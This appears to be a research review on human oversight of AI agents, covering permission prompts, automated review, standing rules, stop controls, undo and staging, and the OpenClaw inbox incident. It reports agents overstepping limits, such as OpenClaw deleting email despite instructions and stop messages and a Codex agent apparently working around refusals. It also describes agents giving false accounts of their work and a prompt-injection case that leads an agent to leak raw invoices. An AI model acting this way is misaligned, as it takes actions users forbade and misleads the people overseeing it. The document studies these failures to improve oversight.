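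This is a sensible way to ration attention only if people recognize the risky requests, and knowing about the dangers may not be enough to make them review those requests closely. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70% of developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who were not. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. This doesn't show that awareness leads to less careful review, but it gives little support to the idea that warnings alone would improve it.

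Salerno and colleagues argue that tools should not treat repeated approval as a preference, because it may only reflect fatigue or a deadline. This is a good argument against systems that learn what to allow from a user's past clicks. If a user approved 50 commands without reading them, such a system would learn to permit actions the user never considered.

Users may also be unable to tell whether an agent has respected a refusal. One interviewee was debugging with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in a mode that was supposed to ask for permission, and refused several requests. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee believed that it had "worked around" the refusals and found this "pretty bizarre". The agent might have found a legitimate alternative, but the interviewee couldn't tell whether it had.

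"Deny" can mean at least two things. A user who refuses to let an agent read her password file may be happy for it to finish the task without a password, or she may want it to drop any approach that needs one. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users choose between refusing an action and ruling out an approach.

Automated review has the same ambiguity. Anthropic wants Claude to look for a safer path after a block, since otherwise every false alarm would stop the work. Claude then has to distinguish a safer path from a workaround, usually without asking the user what she would accept. If Claude chooses badly, the classifier may catch the second attempt, but with the same limited information it had for the first.

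### Oversight under the new default

Auto mode became generally available on July 10, 2026. On August 14 it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and Team plans, as *PSA* (Hall, 2026) reported that day. Users who had already set another default kept it, though some were asked once about switching. By late November, auto mode was the default for terminal sessions on every plan, except in organizations that use Anthropic's configuration for protected health information.

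In late October, Anthropic began making auto mode the default in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans, but its data on the benefits of auto mode come only from Claude Code. Programmers usually keep earlier versions of their files, so they can undo many of an agent's edits. People who use Claude to send email or fill in web forms often can't undo its actions, and they may describe the limits they want less precisely than a programmer would. Automated review may not work as well for them, even if it does better than a tired developer.

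Users can still choose to be asked before Claude acts. Claude's browser extension offers a "Manually approve" mode, formerly "Ask before acting", alongside "Automatically approve". In Claude Code, users can switch modes during a session, and Anthropic still recommends that they review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. But they have to realize that a change will be high-stakes before Claude makes it, and a request to clear out test orders may not look high-stakes.

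Standing rules are more dependable than remembering to switch modes. The caterer's developer could add an ask rule for the command that publishes changes to the website, and Claude Code would prompt her each time, even in auto mode. If she sees one prompt a day instead of 50 about routine commands, she may read it more carefully. However, the rule matches the command as written, so it might not cover a script that does the same thing under another name.

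She can also state limits in the conversation. If she writes "don't push", meaning that Claude should not upload its changes, the classifier blocks attempts to push until she lifts the restriction. But Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, and if it removes that message, the restriction can disappear, which few people would expect. Anthropic tells users who need a "hard guarantee" to add a deny rule.

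Users can check what the classifier blocked more easily than what Claude did. The list of recently blocked actions helps them find false alarms, but it doesn't include harmful actions that the classifier allowed. Reviewing the finished code may not reveal those actions either, since a command can delete data without changing the code. To find them, users need a log of what ran, and they have to read it. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 57.9% of respondents wanted persistent information or audit logs, while only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

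## An experiment comparing three ways to grant permission

Anthropic's study of Claude Code compared having people answer every permission prompt with having a model answer for them. Michael and Roesner found that other commercial agents offered much the same choice in early summer 2026. They also surveyed 21 proposed systems, mostly from researchers, that would give users more say over what an agent may do.

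The survey divides a permission system into three stages. The user states what the agent may do (specification), the system turns her statement into a rule that software can apply (derivation), and then checks the agent's actions against that rule (enforcement). Suppose the caterer types "don't email my suppliers". A model might turn this into a list of blocked addresses, and ordinary code might check every outgoing email against the list. If the model leaves out the fishmonger, he will still get an email, even though enforcement worked.

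Systems differ at every stage. Some let users pick from a fixed menu, others accept ordinary sentences, and five of the 21 proposals have a model predict what the user would allow instead of asking. Enforcement may depend on fixed code, a second model, the user's answers to prompts, or only the agent's cooperation. None of the proposals combined little work for the user, formally defined rules and predictable enforcement. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

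Commercial agents were usually better at letting users change their minds, but most relied on frequent prompts. The main alternative was automated review, which users could barely see or adjust. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that a permission covered, and users could not approve actions in advance. Codex had a clear switch for automated review, but the switch applied to every tool in the session. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, users could not use the app to withdraw access to a folder once they had granted it. New sessions started without that access, but old sessions still had it when reopened.

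Both ChatGPT and Claude have since made it easier to work with fewer permission prompts. Standing rules seem to be a middle option, because the user still makes each decision, but only once.

### Three designs and one simulated day

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this idea on people who don't write software for a living. Yan preregistered the experiment, filing the planned analysis before collecting the data. The 113 participants, all US residents, supervised a scripted assistant through a fictional day of sorting email, getting to the airport and finishing trip plans. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were required for the day's tasks and seven were overreaches, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

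Yan compared three designs. In the first, 34 people allowed or denied every action. In the second, 44 people had help from automated review. A model had judged each action before the study, so eight actions ran without a prompt and the other ten, including all seven overreaches, went to the participant.

The remaining 35 people set four standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five routine actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside these categories and ran automatically. All three groups saw the same plain descriptions, such as "Add $12 travel insurance to your trip".

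| | Approve everything | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreaches blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time on prompts and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Standing rules gave the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, people with rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than people asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval: 8 to 32 points). They also blocked 14.5 points less than people with automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The other two groups let the assistant complete 94% and 97% of the required actions, so their better results did not come from refusing everything.

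The rules removed about seven prompts per person but saved little time. Yan's totals imply that people spent roughly 31 seconds setting the rules and 98 seconds answering prompts. After adjustment, the rules saved 13 seconds compared with approving everything, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Rules might save more over several days, because people would set them only once.

### Why "ask" protected so little

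People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, postponing those decisions, and 16 of the 35 people chose it for all four categories. The other 26 rules settled the decision in advance, with 16 set to "never" and 10 to "allow".

Some people avoided committing themselves even when they seemed to have a firm view. Before the task, everyone answered two questions about each category. In 22 cases, people in the standing-rules group answered both questions with "do it automatically" or both with "never." They set the matching rule in only 11 of those cases.

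The 35 people faced 245 overreaches. "Never" rules blocked 31, "allow" rules let 15 through, and "ask" rules led to prompts for the other 199. People approved 133 of those 199, or two thirds, so 90% of the 148 overreaches that went ahead had a person's explicit approval.

The approval rates were higher in this group for every kind of overreach:

| Overreach | Approve everything | Automated review | Standing rules, when asked |
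|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
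| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The last column makes the difference look larger than it was. Ten people had chosen "never" for private information, so they saw no prompt about their messages and aren't counted in that row. But even counting the people whose rules decided for them, the assistant read private messages for 19 of 35 people with standing rules, compared with 12 of 34 who had to approve everything.

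The experiment doesn't show why people with rules approved more. They may have relaxed because they had already taken a precaution, or treated the prompt as a formality because they had told the assistant to ask. Some approvals contradicted what people had said minutes earlier. In 56 cases, someone had answered "never" to a question about the same kind of action and then received a prompt because of an "ask" rule. People approved 24 of those prompts. A specific price or purpose may have changed their minds, or they may not have been paying much attention.

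Approving an overreach is not always a mistake, however. Yan counted any action the day's tasks didn't require as an overreach, including a call to the airport that almost everyone was happy for the assistant to make. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) found similar tolerance among three computer science students who judged when an agent should act without asking. When the user's instruction covered the action, 81% of their votes were for going ahead, compared with 53% when it didn't. Yan's figures therefore measure how closely the assistant kept to its task, which is only a rough guide to how much harm people avoided. The gap remains without the airport call, since people refused 68% of the other six overreaches when every action needed their approval and 39% when an "ask" rule produced the prompt.

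Participants reported high control in all three designs, with no reliable difference between them. The standing-rules group was right in one sense, because they could have refused any action the assistant asked about, and it would have obeyed. But they often used this control to let the assistant exceed its task. A high control rating is therefore weak evidence that users are protected, even when the control works.

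### How far to trust the result

Nobody in Yan's study could lose money or privacy. People might refuse more often if an assistant tried to read their own messages, but this applies to all three groups, so it doesn't obviously favor one design.

The recruitment is a more serious concern, because the people recruited later could have differed from the rest. Yan first assigned people to the designs at random, then recruited more people only for the standing-rules group because it was small. But in the original sample of 94, people with standing rules also blocked 25 points less overreach than those who approved everything, so the later recruitment didn't create the result.

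The original sample was split into groups of 34, 44 and 16 people, which would be rare if everyone had an equal chance of each design. Perhaps more people gave up when they had to set rules first, and those who stayed were more inclined to say yes. The published checks cover only completed sessions, so they can't rule this out.

Automated review and standing rules may also have worked better in the experiment than they would in a real product. The reviewing model passed all seven overreaches to the participant, whereas Claude Code's classifier missed 17% of real overreaches in Anthropic's March test. If Yan's reviewer had missed the same share, the automated-review group would have blocked about 45% of overreaches instead of 54%, only slightly more than the standing-rules group.

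Yan had likewise assigned every action to its category by hand. A real product would need software to do this, so Yan built and tested a classifier. With a simulated "never" rule, it failed to stop 14% of the tools the rule should have covered. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced this to 11% but raised the share of unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. The missed tools are a failure of derivation, and a user who had chosen "never" would have no reason to suspect it.

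Finally, the designs differed in several ways, including when people decided, how much each decision covered and what they were told about the prompts, so the experiment can't show that writing rules makes people more permissive. A cleaner test would give everyone the same ten prompts and tell half the participants that their own rules had triggered the prompts.

The result is strong evidence against assuming that people are protected just because they wrote rules, but it doesn't show that firm rules fail. None of the day's tasks required private information. If all 35 people had chosen "never" for private information, the group would have blocked 54% of overreaches, about the same as with automated review. But they didn't know the tasks in advance, and the few "never" rules for money, messages and deletion blocked 11 actions that the tasks required.

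### Why people refused more often than in the Claude Code study

Yan's participants refused 60% of overreaches when they had to approve everything, while Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. Approval fatigue explains little of this difference. Yan's sessions were short, with at most 18 prompts, but Anthropic's testers rarely refused even early in a session.

The wording probably matters more. Anyone can understand "Read your private messages", unlike many shell commands. The actions also differed, and people tend to feel more strongly about their money and messages than about files in a test environment.

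Yan's participants also had more reason to be suspicious. The instructions compared their job to supervising a new assistant, and the questions beforehand had described several of the overreaches, including an assistant reading financial accounts without being asked. Overreaches made up seven of the 18 actions. A single planted command among ordinary ones, as in Anthropic's study, is closer to real use, so people would probably refuse overreaches less often in everyday life than in Yan's study.

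No experiment has separated these causes, but refusal rates clearly aren't a fixed trait of users. In Yan's approve-everything group alone, they ranged from 12% for the airport call to 79% for the public post.

### Turning one approval into a limited rule

Yan's participants had to choose rules for whole categories before they had seen any actions. Conleash, the prototype described in *Options, Not Clicks*, instead offers a rule when the agent first needs permission. When an agent wants to email a report, for example, the prompt lets the user limit which files it may attach and who may receive them. The caterer could let the agent send anything in her menus folder to one client. If the agent later tried to send that client her tax return, Conleash would prompt her again.

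A model describes each action by where its data comes from, where the data goes, how sensitive the data is and what the action changes. Fixed code then checks whether the action falls within an earlier approval. Users can also set limits, written in ordinary language, that no later approval can override.

Sixteen people tried both Conleash and conventional prompts. They chose "Always Allow" in 46.3% of their decisions with Conleash, where the option had limits, and in 13.3% with conventional prompts, where it covered everything a tool could do. Conleash let 41.9% of tool requests through under earlier approvals. Fifteen of the 16 people preferred Conleash, and the other had no preference.

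People may therefore be more willing to commit to a rule when it is narrow and they have an example in front of them. The comparison with Yan is loose, however, because most of the 16 participants used AI agents at least weekly, and their tasks were different from Yan's. Conleash correctly enforced 45 of the 48 absolute limits that participants wrote, but it couldn't interpret "don't touch my photos", which many users would consider clear. It also doesn't support time limits such as "allow this today".

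Participants were wary of automated review. Fourteen of the 16 said they would use it only for low-stakes tasks, and one would not use it at all. When the researchers described a case in which automated review classified an action as safe but Conleash would have prompted the user, all 16 preferred Conleash's decision. One thought it "better to be bothered than have catastrophic consequences". Participants might act differently in practice, because they were speaking in an interview with the people who built the tool, and most of them had admitted to dismissing prompts with "Always Allow".

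The researchers also replayed 50 real work sessions with coding agents and found 291 actions that went beyond what the user had already approved. Conleash flagged 278 of them, while Claude Code's auto mode blocked six. In one session, an agent that had permission to work in one project deleted a folder in another, and auto mode allowed the deletion as an ordinary file operation. The test suited Conleash because its makers used their own definition of a boundary to decide which actions counted as overreaches. Auto mode checks for actions that are dangerous in themselves, and many of the 285 it allowed may have been harmless. The two kinds of check could be used together, but a flag from Conleash only produces another prompt, and Yan's participants approved most of the overreaches that their own rules flagged for approval.

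### What to put in a prompt

The best evidence on wording comes from requests that look harmless by themselves. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to send her auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so a prompt that shows only these details gives her no reason to refuse.

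Eighty volunteers each reviewed 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four prompt designs. The most complete design began with the user's original instruction and stated the combined effect of the agent's steps in a sentence, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows".

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
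| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Organizing those facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the difference between the last two designs could be due to chance. Organizing them this way did save about five seconds per decision. When the danger depended on a chain of several steps, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with either design. The volunteers saw only correct statements, and a confident but wrong one could mislead people.

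If unsafe requests are rare, the fullest prompt mostly adds mistaken refusals and delay. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them unsafe, and people respond at the rates in the table. Compared with the short description, the fullest prompt would prevent about three more unsafe actions, but people would refuse about 58 more legitimate requests and spend almost five more hours deciding. They would probably stop reading long before the thousandth prompt. Detailed prompts therefore make sense only for a small number of actions.

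### When to ask

Irreversible actions are the best candidates for permission prompts. In one of Pochampally's scenarios, a user asks an agent to clean up generated files in her Downloads folder. She has 30 days to restore an image the agent moves to the Trash, but she can't recover one it permanently deletes, so asking before a permanent deletion is worth the interruption.

The product should enforce this question rather than leave it to the agent's judgment. Pochampally tested ten models, and all of them were less willing to act without asking when an action was irreversible. But they asked less often when carrying out tasks themselves than when judging a proposed action. One model stopped to ask in 47.5% of cases when judging, but in only 4.2% when acting.

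An action's reversibility may also be a better guide than how important it seems, as the student study by Pochampally and colleagues suggested. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems make reversibility clearer, which would help users notice the difference between "delete" and "move to Trash" before they answer.

For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, followed by a chance to undo. This avoids a prompt but helps only if she is watching or notices the mistake later. After several similar approvals, the product could also suggest a narrow rule, such as always allowing messages to one recipient, but the user should have to confirm it. Before the user chooses "ask" for a whole category, the product could show her examples of the prompts she would get.

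Asking at selected points can also save time. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 people supervise agents that made mistakes during long tasks. When the agent stopped for confirmation at points chosen to minimize expected total time, people finished 13.5% faster than when they checked only at the end, and 81% preferred the confirmation stops. The study measured speed and preference, so it doesn't show that the same points would catch dangerous actions. The caterer might want one check halfway through a long batch of invoices to avoid rework, and another just before the agent sends them, because she can't take them back.

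## The OpenClaw inbox incident: stopping an agent and undoing its actions

On February 23, 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, posted that an AI agent had begun deleting her email although she had told it to confirm before acting. The agent was OpenClaw, the open-source program that Pochampally and colleagues' students had used. It was running on her Mac mini, and she couldn't stop it from her phone. Her post drew close to 10 million views, according to Fortune (2026).

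### What Yue reported

Willison (2026) reproduced two of Yue's posts and a description of her screenshot. Yue had asked OpenClaw to check the inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". At 6:00 PM she asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW".

The agent kept running commands. A comment in one of them described a "nuclear option" of moving everything older than February 15 to the trash, except emails on a keep list. Yue ran to the Mac mini and ended the agent's processes.

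Afterward she asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction. *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, from The Daily Star, quotes the agent's reply that it did remember and had broken the rule by trashing and archiving hundreds of emails. The agent added that it had saved a hard rule to its memory requiring it to show the plan and get approval before acting.

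This reply is poor evidence of what went wrong. Yue's question had just restated the instruction, so the agent could say it remembered even if the instruction had been missing while it deleted her email.

### Later explanations

Yue blamed compaction, in which OpenClaw, like Claude Code, shortens a long conversation by replacing its older parts with a summary. Her method had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. She wrote that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that the agent lost her original instruction. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes this explanation to Yue and does not present it as an independent finding.

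The explanation is plausible because the same thing has happened to other people. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that 28 of 290 public reports involved instructions that disappeared when an agent compacted a long session.

But a missing instruction doesn't fully explain why the agent started deleting email. Tom's Hardware reports that it was already archiving old email from other accounts when Yue added this inbox. Perhaps the summary kept that task and dropped the restriction on the new inbox. OpenClaw may also still have had instructions to be proactive. Yue said she had deleted all the instructions of that kind she could find but might have missed something, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. She called this "the part I haven't figured out yet".

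Compaction also doesn't explain why her stop messages failed, since she had only just sent them. PC Gamer quotes a reply on X with a simpler explanation: OpenClaw aborts its work if the user sends the word "stop" by itself, which Yue never did. Someone watching her email disappear might easily type a few extra words, but PC Gamer thought this was odd enough to raise the possibility that the incident wasn't real.

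OpenClaw's developers made the stop control accept more phrases instead of leaving users to learn the right word. A test version that OpenClaw (2026) released just after the incident recognized "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", allowed punctuation at the end, and added stop words in other languages. OpenClaw's documentation now lists all three of Yue's stop messages.

### Asking the model and stopping the program

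An agent consists of a model and an ordinary program that runs it, often called a harness. The harness sends the conversation to the model, which might respond with a request to move 20 emails to the trash. The harness moves them, adds the result to the conversation and sends the updated conversation back to the model. This loop continues until the task ends.

The instruction "Confirm before acting" is text in that conversation, so it works only if it is still there when the model produces its next request and the model follows it. An enforced stop makes the harness break the loop, regardless of what the model would have done next.

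OpenClaw users type stop commands and ordinary messages in the same chat box. If a message matches a phrase on OpenClaw's list of stop commands, the harness aborts the task. Otherwise, the message goes to the model. "Stop deleting my email" is not on the current list, so OpenClaw would presumably send it to the model, and nothing in the chat box would warn the user.

What an ordinary message does depends on a setting. OpenClaw's later documentation, which may not match Yue's setup in February, describes these possibilities:

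| What the user sends | What happens to the work in progress |
|---|---|
| An ordinary message, by default | The message can redirect the agent, but tools already running continue |
| An ordinary message in "followup" or "collect" mode | The message waits for a later turn |
| An ordinary message in "interrupt" mode | The message aborts the current run and replaces it |
| A listed stop phrase, by itself | The task aborts |

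The default works well for small corrections. If the caterer writes "use the spring menu" while an agent is preparing a quote, she doesn't want the agent to throw away its work. But the default works badly in emergencies, because a frightened user probably expects any message containing "stop" to stop the agent.

The harness could also have enforced Yue's original instruction by asking her before every deletion, or she could have connected the inbox with read-only permission. The agent's new "hard rule" offers less protection. Saving it to memory may help it survive compaction, but the model could still ignore it. The study of file damage counted 38 reports in which agents ignored instructions, more than the 28 in which the instructions had disappeared. One agent said it tends to "skip the step of checking the rules" when it is busy with a problem.

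### Pause, stop and takeover

Pausing an agent halts it but keeps the task so it can resume later, while stopping it ends the task. In a takeover, the agent waits while the user operates the browser or app herself, and she may then hand control back.

Products combine these controls in different ways. Replit's software-building agent lets users queue a message for later, press "Steer now" to move it into the current turn, or press Stop to interrupt the work. These separate buttons make the user's choice clearer than a single chat box does. Takeover is more common in agents that use a web browser. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, asked users to take over to enter passwords and payment details, and OpenAI said it took no screenshots while they did. Google introduced Gemini Agent later that year and said users could take over at any time.

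A stop control has to be within reach wherever the user learns of the problem. Yue saw the deletions on her phone, but she had to run to the only control that worked for her. The control also has to stop everything the agent has started. The reply on X advised sending "stop" several times if several tasks were waiting. OpenClaw can also pass work to certain outside agents that can't accept messages mid-turn. A correction sent to one of them waits until the turn ends, so OpenClaw tells users to cancel first if they want the work to stop.

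Speed matters because agents act quickly. The number of unwanted actions is roughly:

actions before the stop = actions per second × (seconds to notice + seconds to reach the control + seconds for the stop to work)

Suppose the caterer's assistant starts archiving two emails a second. She notices after 60 seconds, takes 90 seconds to get to her laptop, and the stop command takes 5 seconds to work. By then the assistant has archived 310 emails. If she could reach a stop button on her phone in 5 seconds, the total would fall to 140. Most of the remaining delay would be the 60 seconds before she noticed, which a stop button can't shorten.

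The user also needs to know what state the work is in. If the caterer stops an agent that has sent 17 of 40 invoices, she needs a list of the 17. If another invoice may have been on its way when she pressed the button, the product should mark its status as uncertain rather than unsent. Some operations are safer to interrupt than others. An agent that copies a folder before deleting the original can stop between the two steps without losing anything, but one that deletes the old menu before writing the new one would lose the menu if it stopped there.

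Resuming a task creates its own risks. An agent that restarts the invoices from the beginning would bill 17 clients twice. After a user takes over, the agent has to check what she changed, because the page may no longer match what it last saw. A product also has to distinguish an accidental interruption from a deliberate stop. Since September 2026, OpenClaw can resume eligible interrupted tasks after a restart, according to its *Release notes* (2026). This is useful after a power cut, but someone who killed the program to save her inbox needs to be sure that the deletions won't continue when she reopens the program.

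### Changing the task halfway through

Users usually interrupt an agent to correct it rather than to stop an emergency. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents handle interruptions. They gave six models 165 web tasks, such as finding directions on a map or editing an online store, and interrupted each task about 60% of the way through. The new message added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a detail, but never told the agent to stop.

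When the message added a requirement, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, completed 55% of the tasks within 30 further actions, and the weakest, Mistral Large 3, completed about 23%. Most of the successes came within ten actions of the interruption. Newer models would probably do better, since all six models tested date from 2025.

These scores don't show how much harm the interruption itself did. The comparison runs never received the new information, so they were bound to fail most tasks. A fairer comparison would give the agent the complete request at the start. Without that comparison, an agent that is bad at using maps looks the same as one that is bad at handling interruptions.

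In one failed run, a user asked an agent to compare walking and driving times to a university, then added that the trip should start at Randyland, a museum in Pittsburgh. The agent left the old starting point in the form and reported times for the wrong route. An agent can acknowledge a correction in the chat without changing the work, so users who redirect an agent should check the form or file as well as the reply.

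### Whether anyone is watching

A stop button helps only if someone notices that the agent has gone wrong. Many agent tasks last a minute or two. Pu, Cai and colleagues call this a micro-wait in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026). They interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who used agents every day. Ten often watched the agent for mistakes, and one had stopped a run after seeing it look in the wrong folder. But watching felt like wasted time, and 11 reported switching to other work.

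Those who stayed often couldn't follow the agent's running account of its reasoning. One said "I don't know what it's doing" and described their approach as "I basically trust it". Another regularly missed that a run had finished, even when watching for it.

Pu and colleagues then built Sidecar, a chat panel beside the agent that points out decisions the user didn't ask the agent to make and suggests ideas to explore. It can't act on the work itself. In an experiment, 16 participants spent 35% of their waiting time on other browser tabs without Sidecar and 13% with it. They also reported more mental effort with Sidecar. The researchers measured attention and involvement, not how many harmful actions people stopped, and someone busy in the side panel may still miss a bad command in the main one.

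Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed Claude Code sessions from a much larger group of users in late 2025 and early 2026, before automated review became the default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Over roughly the same range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to 9%. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

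Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each action in advance, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. The company concludes that good oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters" and argues against rules requiring approval of every action.

However, The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, and most turns probably contain nothing worth stopping, so this doesn't prove neglect any more than a high approval rate does.

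The two trends could come from different people, which weakens Anthropic's interpretation. Among 100 experienced users who each take the same number of turns, 40 might approve everything automatically and never interrupt, while the other 60 approve actions by hand and interrupt 15% of their turns. The group would then show 40% automatic approval and a 9% interruption rate, even though none of the users who approved automatically were monitoring the agent. The interruption rate within automatically approved sessions would help settle the question, but Anthropic doesn't report it.

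People also interrupt for reasons unrelated to safety. The most common reason, behind 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks, and that the original default pushed new users toward approving each action.

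The data therefore show that experienced users still intervene, but not whether they intervene in time. Claude also stops on its own to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. This helps when the model recognizes that it is unsure. In Yue's case, the agent carried on without asking, and she caught it only because she happened to look at her phone.

### Records and undo

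Yue's emails may have been easier to recover than her post suggests, because the commands in her screenshot moved Gmail messages to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days. But messages an agent sends cannot be taken back once people have read them. The Daily Star cites a Bloomberg report about Chris Boyd, a software engineer whose OpenClaw agent sent more than 500 unwanted messages after he gave it access to iMessage.

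Even with a trash folder, undoing the agent's actions requires a record of which messages it moved. The trash may also contain messages the user deleted herself, so restoring everything would bring those back too. Archived messages are harder to separate, because they are mixed in with thousands that she archived on purpose. The agent's admission that it had moved "hundreds" of emails would not help her identify them. She would need a list of the moved messages and their original locations, preferably with a button to put them all back.

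In the study of file damage, among reports where the outcome was known, 40% of the harm was partly or completely unrecoverable, 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% was easy to repair. The true share of permanent losses is probably lower, because people are more likely to post about a wiped drive than about a file they quickly restored.

The agents' accounts of their actions were unreliable. In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, it continued as if nothing had happened, and in 11% it gave a false account, such as invented test results. One agent reported "No problems occurred" immediately after erasing a file. An activity log should therefore come from the harness or the file system, not from the model's description of its work.

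A record of the agent's actions shows the user which files or emails changed, so she doesn't have to predict a command's effect as she would with a permission prompt.

| Control | When the user decides | What she sees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | Before the action | The proposed action | She may not be able to predict its effects |
| Record with undo | After the action | What changed | She may notice too late, or the effect may be irreversible |
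| Staging | After the work, but before it affects the real files | All the proposed changes together | She may accept them without reading |

The researchers' prototype, YoloFS, uses staging. The agent works on what looks like the user's files, but YoloFS keeps every change separate until the user accepts or discards it. The agent can't accept its own changes. YoloFS also saves a snapshot after each command, so the agent can inspect the effects and undo them if something looks wrong.

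In 11 test tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents using YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the agent took the changes to be part of the task, but they remained staged, so a user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time with or without YoloFS, but needed fewer responses from the user with it. The tests don't show whether a tired user at the end of a long session would reject a bad staged change.

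Git, the tool many programmers use to keep earlier versions of their files, is a weaker safeguard. It doesn't track files outside the project, and in 42% of the reports the researchers examined for impact, the harm reached beyond the project. An agent can also delete the folder that holds the history, and a backup only protects against an agent that can't alter it.

If an agent reads a password and sends it elsewhere, no record or snapshot can reverse the leak, so YoloFS prompts the user before the agent opens sensitive files.

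Irreversible actions are individually rare, but the risk accumulates over a long task. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of nearly a million agent actions on its developer platform appeared irreversible. About half of the actions in the sample involved software engineering, where undoing is unusually easy. At that 0.8% rate, a task of 100 independent actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one irreversible action. Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab separately studied Claude conversations from April and May 2026 and found, according to Anthropic's summary, that more than half involved delegating work that affects other people or is hard to undo.

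### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to monitor the system, override or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

The last phrase requires more than Yue had, because killing a program halts it but may leave a task half finished. But Article 14 sets no time limit for stopping and doesn't require the control to work from a phone.

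It also doesn't cover most personal assistants. High-risk systems include those intended for listed uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and grading exams, and safety components in certain regulated products. An agent that tidies an inbox would not normally qualify. But if the caterer lived in the EU and set up a general-purpose agent to rank applicants for a kitchen job, the system could become high-risk, and she might take on the legal duties of its provider. The Act originally set most of these duties to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying those for the listed uses until as late as December 2027.

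## Quiet hours and parental controls in ChatGPT

In most of the cases so far, people set limits on themselves, but with parental controls a parent chooses the setting and a teenager has to follow it. ChatGPT has had parental controls since September 2025, and many families could use them. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which almost one in three teenagers in the United States used a chatbot daily, and ChatGPT was the most popular.

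### Two meanings of quiet hours

ChatGPT's quiet hours block a teenager's access to ChatGPT, including the agent ChatGPT Work, during the hours a parent schedules, according to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*. This setting limits use, but quiet hours can instead limit when a product contacts its users.

Quiet hours that stop an assistant from contacting the user are useful when it sends scheduled or unprompted messages. Suppose a caterer has an agent check for new orders every hour and alert her phone. If she sets quiet hours for alerts from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., the agent can keep checking but must hold its alerts until morning. If she blocks access to the agent instead, she can't open it at 11 p.m. to correct a quote, and an alert might still wake her. OpenAI describes its setting only as a block on access, so parents can't tell from that description whether it also silences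 notifications.

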